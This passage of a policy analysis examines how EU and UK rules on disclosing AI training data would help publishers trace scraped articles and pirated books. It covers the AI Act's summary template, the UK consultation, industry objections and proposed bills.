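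Providers that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) when the powers began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Some had published no summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive another and then a fine.

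The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool. A publisher could use it to report that a provider's summary lacked the required list of domains, though any resulting fine would not compensate the author. The publisher probably couldn't use it to find out whether a developer used a particular book, because the Commission's notice says the AI Office will check summaries without any "work-by-work assessment".

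The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that it gave the Commission sole supervision of AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, and of those built into very large platforms and search engines. Providers still have to publish training summaries, and OpenAI used the July 2025 template for GPT-6 Astra that September. More changes are possible, as the Commission held a consultation on copyright and AI, among other subjects, until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

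### A scraped article

Suppose the small press with the herring book also publishes a history journal, and puts one article on its website for anyone to read. The press wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the article.

With the crawler's name, the press can search its server logs for GPTBot and see whether and when it fetched the article, but it can't tell whether OpenAI kept the text after filtering. OpenAI published no proper list of domains. Such a list would show whether OpenAI had used anything from the press's site, but only if the site was large enough to reach the top 10%, and a small journal's site might not be.

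The article may instead have come through Common Crawl. The press can search that archive's public index for the page's address, but it would again learn only that the article was available to OpenAI. If ChatGPT looks the article up to answer a question, the compulsory part of the summary doesn't cover that use.

A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows why this omission matters. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In a non-binding opinion of 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He considered it likely, however, that the chatbot had used them to answer questions, and he treated that as the relevant part of the case. The publisher thus had a stronger case about a use that providers need not describe in their summaries.

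### A book from a pirate library

The herring book is harder to trace. The press can't look through a pirate site's server logs, and the summary lists no titles. At best, the press can learn that the developer used a collection that included the book.

Whether a developer must name Books3 depends partly on the dataset's size. Books3 held about 197,000 books, or around 26 billion tokens at roughly 130,000 tokens per book. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, Books3 would make up about 0.3% of it, far below the 3% at which a dataset counts as large. The developer could cover it with a general description of its smaller datasets, so it would probably not have to name Books3 in a modern model's summary.

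A bigger pirate library might pass the threshold. The collections in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held around seven million works, which at the same length would come to about 9% of that text. But the developer would have to volunteer the library's name in a public document, effectively admitting that it had copied pirated books. Since the AI Office does not check individual works, a dishonest developer might prefer the risk of a fine to the near certainty of a lawsuit.

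The summary also leaves out material that a developer acquired but did not use for training. A developer that downloaded a pirate library and never trained on it would not have to report the library, although the claim that Anthropic settled in *Bartz* concerned pirated copies the company had stored.

### What publishers have said about the EU model

Conway was willing to accept the EU version of transparency in November 2023, when EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. The Commission did not publish the present template until 20 months later, so Conway was not approving that template. The Association later demanded records of what developers use, which goes well beyond what the template requires.

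The Creative Rights in AI Coalition later advised the Lords against copying the EU. In Europe, 38 organisations representing creators and rights holders have also jointly complained that the Commission's measures do not give them enough information to exercise their rights, according to Maynard. These organisations came from across the creative industries, not only from book publishing.

### Designs that disclose less or more

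California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, is less demanding than the EU rule in most respects. Developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 had to post a high-level summary of their datasets by 1 January 2026. They must give the sources or owners of the datasets and say whether the data includes copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed it. The law requires no list of websites and sets no penalty of its own. A developer can truthfully answer that its data includes copyrighted works, which a publisher would already have assumed.

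A government could keep a short public summary and also require developers to answer rights holders' questions about particular works. A publisher would send a book's details and perhaps some of its text, and the developer would search its records and reply. Text matching would be important because file names don't always identify the author, as with Books3. This design would also address much of the worry about trade secrets, because an answer about one book reveals nothing about the rest of the data or how the developer filtered it. If only the owners of works could ask about them, a competitor would find it hard to reconstruct the whole list.

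It has two weaknesses. Owners would have to ask every developer about every title, which is the problem Conway's searchable repository was meant to solve. They would also have to trust the developer when it answered no.

In March 2026 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended detailed statutory transparency duties, with confidential disclosure to a regulator, which could help with trust. A regulator that holds the full records can check a developer's answers, and the developer can't easily refuse to provide those records on the ground that competitors would see them. But a small publisher can't sue based on a record it isn't allowed to see. For small publishers, much would depend on whether the regulator could tell them that their work was in the records, or could itself act against the developer.

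| Design | What the press learns about its article | What it learns about its pirated book |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Perhaps that the developer scraped websites | Perhaps the name of a dataset |
| EU template, fully completed | Whether its site was among the top 10% scraped | The name of the collection, if it was large enough; no titles |
| OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra | That OpenAI uses GPTBot and Common Crawl | That OpenAI filters out some pirate sites |
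| Public summary plus compulsory answers | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Lords committee's proposal | Depends on what the regulator may pass on | Depends on what the regulator may pass on |
| Kidron's clause 49B | Whether the developer used it, including for retrieval | Whether the developer used it |

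## How technology firms and the UK government have replied

Most technology firms that answered the government's consultation accepted that AI developers should disclose something about their training data. They wanted disclosure to be general and led by industry, and objected mainly to identifying individual works. The government agrees with publishers that disclosure can help them assert their rights, but has put off deciding whether to require disclosure.

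### The consultation results

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses. The UK government reported in March 2026 that over 90% of respondents to the question on disclosure said developers should reveal the sources of their training material. On the wider choice of policy, 81% preferred requiring a licence in all cases.

Neither figure measures public opinion. Anyone could respond, most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters that interested organisations had circulated. Copies of the same letter show that an organisation can mobilise its supporters, but they don't add new arguments. The question also asked about "sources", so people could agree whether they wanted developers to name a few large datasets or every book title.

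The two sides still disagreed over detail when the government brought them together in technical working groups in November and December 2025. Participants broadly agreed that disclosure should be "meaningful and actionable" but not on how much detail that required. The technology industry is divided too. Antony Walker of techUK, a trade body with almost 1,200 member companies, told the Communications and Digital Committee on 9 December 2025 that transparency was probably the area where its members' views varied most. Some members are rights holders themselves.

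OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, supported a broad copyright exception with no opt-out, which would have made disclosure much less important. OpenAI argued that the exception would give companies legal certainty before they invested billions of pounds, and Anthropic argued that it would also improve safety and reduce bias. The government expected such an exception to come with minimal transparency duties. Publishers would have lost the right to object to most training in the UK, and would not have received most of the information they are asking for.

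### Identifying works and their owners

Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include many of the largest AI developers, told the committee that a single work can involve several complicated copyrights. A web page might contain an article, a photograph and a song lyric, each with a different owner. Viscount Colville, a committee member who works in television, replied that broadcasters also find tracing owners complicated but have to do it. Sinclair said tracing them was impossible for a model trained on billions of sources.

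His objection is stronger against licensing every work than against disclosing which works a developer used. A developer can list a title without knowing who owns it, and the owner can then recognise it. Owners can do this fairly easily for a novel, which usually has one author and one publisher. An anthology or an illustrated textbook has more owners, but the contributors normally know which book they are in.

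Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which represents early-stage British technology companies, pointed out that there is no copyright register that developers could check their data against. Copyright in the UK arises automatically, so nobody has a complete list. Rights holders answer that many works already carry usable identifiers. The News Media Association, the newspaper publishers' body, asked for file names, publishers' names and digital object identifiers (DOIs), permanent codes for online documents. Most journal articles have a DOI, and most commercially published books have an ISBN.

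ISBNs would solve much of the problem for books. But an ISBN identifies an edition, so the hardback and e-book of the same novel have different numbers, and it doesn't show who owns the copyright. Some self-published e-books have no ISBN. A pirated file may have lost the page with the number, or the developer may have removed that page when cleaning the text. Developers could still match a large share of their book files to existing catalogues, which they could not do for anonymous posts on a web forum.

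### Keeping and publishing the records

Developers also told the government that they remove duplicates and poor-quality text before training, so a list of everything they downloaded would include works the model was never trained on. The government does not say which developers made this point.

Publishers also care about the discarded files because they object to unlicensed collection and storage as well as training. A developer could meet this objection by recording which files it collected and which remained after filtering.

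The difficulty of doing that is disputed. Colville said a witness had told the committee a week earlier that developers have to keep detailed records of the databases they use to build models, and that they could disclose enough to reproduce them. Sinclair disagreed. He thought the witness had helped develop some models but had not thought through what a legal requirement would involve. He said companies would have to produce "billions if not trillions of URLs", which he called "the largest regulatory disclosure in history".

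A list of web addresses is much smaller than the pages it describes. At 80 characters each, a billion addresses would take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A trillion would take up about 80 terabytes, which would be awkward to publish but feasible for a company that stores the pages themselves.

Books are a far smaller problem. At 200 characters per entry, a catalogue of the about seven million volumes in the *Bartz* pirate collections would take up about 1.4 gigabytes, though identifying the files accurately would be difficult.

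### The cost to start-ups

The Startup Coalition's main concern in its consultation response was accuracy. It said developers could try to automate the disclosure of individual works, but people would have to correct the mistakes, and start-ups "do not have this luxury". It feared that new companies would leave the market. Ali told the Lords that storing the data and making it searchable would also be expensive.

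Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, gave the government more encouraging evidence. It said its own transparency initiatives showed that proper documentation "does not create undue burdens when appropriate tools are available", and that the best-documented datasets on its platform were also the most downloaded. This may be partly because people put more effort into documenting datasets that are already popular. More importantly, this kind of documentation describes a dataset's contents and licence terms and need not list every work in it. Hugging Face's evidence therefore answers the complaint that summaries are too burdensome, but not the Startup Coalition's complaint about individual works.

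Some respondents proposed a compromise in which developers would name their databases publicly, but give details of individual works only when a rights holder wanted to check for a specific breach. These checks would resemble subject access requests, which let people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. A start-up that received no requests would have little to do, although it would still need to keep records from the beginning. A law could also set lighter duties for small companies, as Kidron's clause 49B allowed.

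Ali raised another problem for start-ups, one that unintentionally supports the publishers' case. She expected many British firms to build products on other companies' models, and worried that they might be liable for material in a model they could not inspect. RELX had made a similar point in favour of disclosure, telling the government that a public list would let businesses further down the chain judge the quality and authenticity of the works used. Ali thought UK rules would never reach models trained in the United States. If they did, small firms that build on those models would be among those to benefit.

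### Trade secrets and poisoned data

A developer's choice of data can give it an advantage over competitors. Walker told the Lords that if a company had to reveal how it built its model when training in the UK but not in the US, its lawyers would tell it to train in the US. UK Interactive Entertainment, the video games trade body, warned the government that disclosure could also breach confidentiality agreements.

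Walker's argument is a valid objection to a duty that applies only to training in the UK. Rules like the EU's or Kidron's apply wherever training happens, so a company could avoid them only by keeping its model out of the market. Protecting trade secrets is still a reasonable ground for refusing to publish a complete list, but a much weaker one for refusing to answer a publisher's question about its own book or to give a regulator the records in confidence.

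Sinclair's security argument concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it, hoping to change how the model behaves. He said overly detailed disclosure would provide "an instruction manual for poisoning these models". This is plausible for websites that anyone can edit, especially if a developer visits them repeatedly, but less so for books. An attacker who learns that a model was trained on a particular novel cannot change the published text, though he could upload an altered copy to a pirate library. A list of titles without the source of each file would help an attacker little, but publishers also want to know how developers obtained their books.

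### Whether rights holders need the information

Walker also questioned whether detailed disclosure was necessary for licensing. He cited a list of 36 significant deals between developers and large rights holders over the previous year, most of them in the United States, where he said there were no transparency requirements. He asked how company boards had approved the deals if nobody could value the material without detailed information.

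This argument is convincing for large rights holders, and the Publishers Association's own evidence of a growing licensing market supports it. It is less convincing for a small publisher with nothing exclusive to supply. Walker acknowledged that smaller rights holders might not be able to reach such valuations on their own, and suggested collective licensing.

Sinclair went further and questioned the purpose of disclosure. He argued that if the UK allowed unlicensed training, developers would be reporting lawful activity, and if it didn't, they would train elsewhere, leaving no UK training to disclose. He also said that people who sue because a model's output resembles their work need only the output as evidence.

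But publishers also object to copying during training, which the output may not reveal. Sinclair accepted that training involves copying and said other countries had created exceptions for that reason. The UK has no such exception for commercial training. His point about training abroad is stronger after *Getty*, because a publisher that learns of copying in America may still have no claim in Britain. The publisher might still use the information to sue in America or ask for a licence.

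### Matching the EU

Several AI providers told the government that close alignment with the EU would simplify their obligations. Others warned that two different systems would be especially expensive for individual developers and small firms. The government does not identify either group. Sinclair told the Lords that a summary was the only practical form of disclosure, but that the EU was "really struggling" to implement its version. Colville had read that Meta saw even the EU's position as overreach and that Google thought it too demanding.

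Before the Commission published its template, many creative-industry respondents expected the EU system to be ineffective, although some called it a step in the right direction. Copying that template would save developers money but add little for British publishers. A more demanding UK rule would cost more, mostly because developers would have to keep detailed records, but they could also use those records to complete the EU summary.

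### What the impact assessment weighed

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic impact assessment that Parliament had required, gives no monetary value for the costs or benefits of disclosure. Ministers said the evidence was changing too quickly, and they did not choose a preferred option.

The assessment supports the publishers' description of the problem. It treats the information gap between developers and rights holders as a market failure, and cites a survey by an artists' collecting society in which 22% of respondents had identified their work in AI training and 63% were unsure. Disclosure could reduce the "huge and prohibitive" sums that people involved in lawsuits said they were spending to obtain evidence. It could also help small rights holders, or the bodies that represent them, bring cases they would otherwise consider too risky. The government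 cautioned that the remaining litigation costs would deter many of them.

Officials were closer to the technology firms on feasibility. They thought developers could produce high-level summaries fairly easily, would find detailed and auditable reports harder, and might be unable to disclose every work. They did not estimate the cost of any of these. They also noted that large rights holders already operating in the EU might notice little difference if the UK adopted rules of similar scope, so the high-level summaries that officials considered most practical would add least for a large publisher.

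The assessment's most serious warning was that developers might withdraw from the UK. It noted that Meta had cancelled the EU release of a Llama model in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but that developers had not left the EU over its transparency requirements. The government estimated that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the UK economy in 2030, and warned that the country could miss some of this if leading models became unavailable there.

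That warning concerned a package that combined disclosure with a requirement to license the copyright works in any model offered in the UK, even one trained abroad, so it doesn't show the effect of a disclosure law alone. Paying for those licences could cost a developer far more than keeping a list. In the same assessment, the government separately warned that strict disclosure rules could lead some large developers of closed models to delay or avoid a UK release, if the rules exposed proprietary datasets or other valuable information. It said this would depend on the cost, on whether other major markets had similar rules, and on whether developers could comply without revealing sensitive information. It did not estimate how likely such withdrawals were or how much they would reduce growth.

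It is also unclear how much the licences would cost. The government calculated that worldwide revenue from AI training datasets was about 1% of total AI investment in 2024. The Publishers Association had cited a report putting licensing at 0.1% of developers' budgets, and argued that spending could grow significantly if copyright were easier to enforce. Low spending might mean that data is cheap, or that developers haven't paid for most of what they use.

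### The March 2026 decision

When ministers published the assessment and the accompanying report on 18 March 2026, they said an opt-out was no longer their preferred policy. The UK government proposed to develop best practice on disclosure with industry and other experts, including companies that build their models abroad. This work would "inform any future potential legislation", and ministers would consider the case for a regulator if they decided to legislate. Meanwhile, they would monitor how rules worked in the EU and elsewhere.

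Best practice could help if it produced an agreed way to record and identify works, which a later law could make compulsory. Without a law, it depends on developers choosing to supply information that might be used to sue them, and those with a lot to hide would have especially little reason to do so.

Ministers also declined to change copyright law for models trained overseas. The Publishers Association had argued in its consultation response that making a model available in the UK "amounts to copyright infringement" if the developer trained it abroad on content protected by UK copyright. The government left that question to the courts in *Getty*. Conway welcomed the government's change of course but kept asking for transparency legislation.

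The Lords committee had asked for detailed statutory duties that month. In its report, the government promised only to "carefully consider" the committee's findings as it continued its work.

### The petition and the committee chair's letter

Edward Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, opened on 29 April 2026 and asked for a law requiring developers to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. By 12 August it had passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade replied on 27 August that it was considering what information creators would find useful and what developers "could reasonably provide". It said it would consider a statutory duty as part of a wider review of how creators control their work online. The reply left legislation possible but added no commitment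 to the March position.

By October it was unclear which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote on 13 October to ask Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries, where responsibility lay after a reorganisation of government departments. A different department from Murray's had answered the petition. Dinenage also asked when the government would publish its review of creator control, including the best practice on input transparency, and requested answers by 30 October. She asked too about other parts of the March programme that had dates attached, such as the consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness), which the government had originally planned for summer 2026.

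### Damian Hinds's bill on web crawlers

Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP and former minister, has proposed a narrower law. The UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) would set up registration for certain bot operators and place duties on them, including when they access other people's online material. InPublishing reported that operators that systematically copy content from UK websites would have to declare who they are and what they are doing. Hinds drafted the bill with the News Media Association, according to Press Gazette's *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, and it reflects newspapers' problems more than book publishers'.

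Hinds told the Alton Herald (*MP launches bid to protect local journalism from AI bots*) that publishers should be able to see who is accessing their work, then block them, let them in or agree a price. Some developers, including OpenAI, already name their crawlers. The bill would matter most for operators that use unlabelled crawlers to get around a website's restrictions, though they may also be the hardest to identify and punish.

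A journal publisher could use the information to control access to articles on its own site, including when an AI system fetches them to answer a question. It would learn much less about past copying, because registering a crawler now doesn't show what its operator copied in 2021 or which of those copies went into a model. Blocking the crawler doesn't remove the text from a model already trained on it. The bill also does little for a novelist whose book a developer downloaded from a pirate library, because the developer never had to visit the publisher's website.

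The bill was due to have its second reading, the first Commons debate on its general principles, on 16 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiggin. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbench MP rather than the government. Out-Law's *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues* described government backing as central to whether it could progress.
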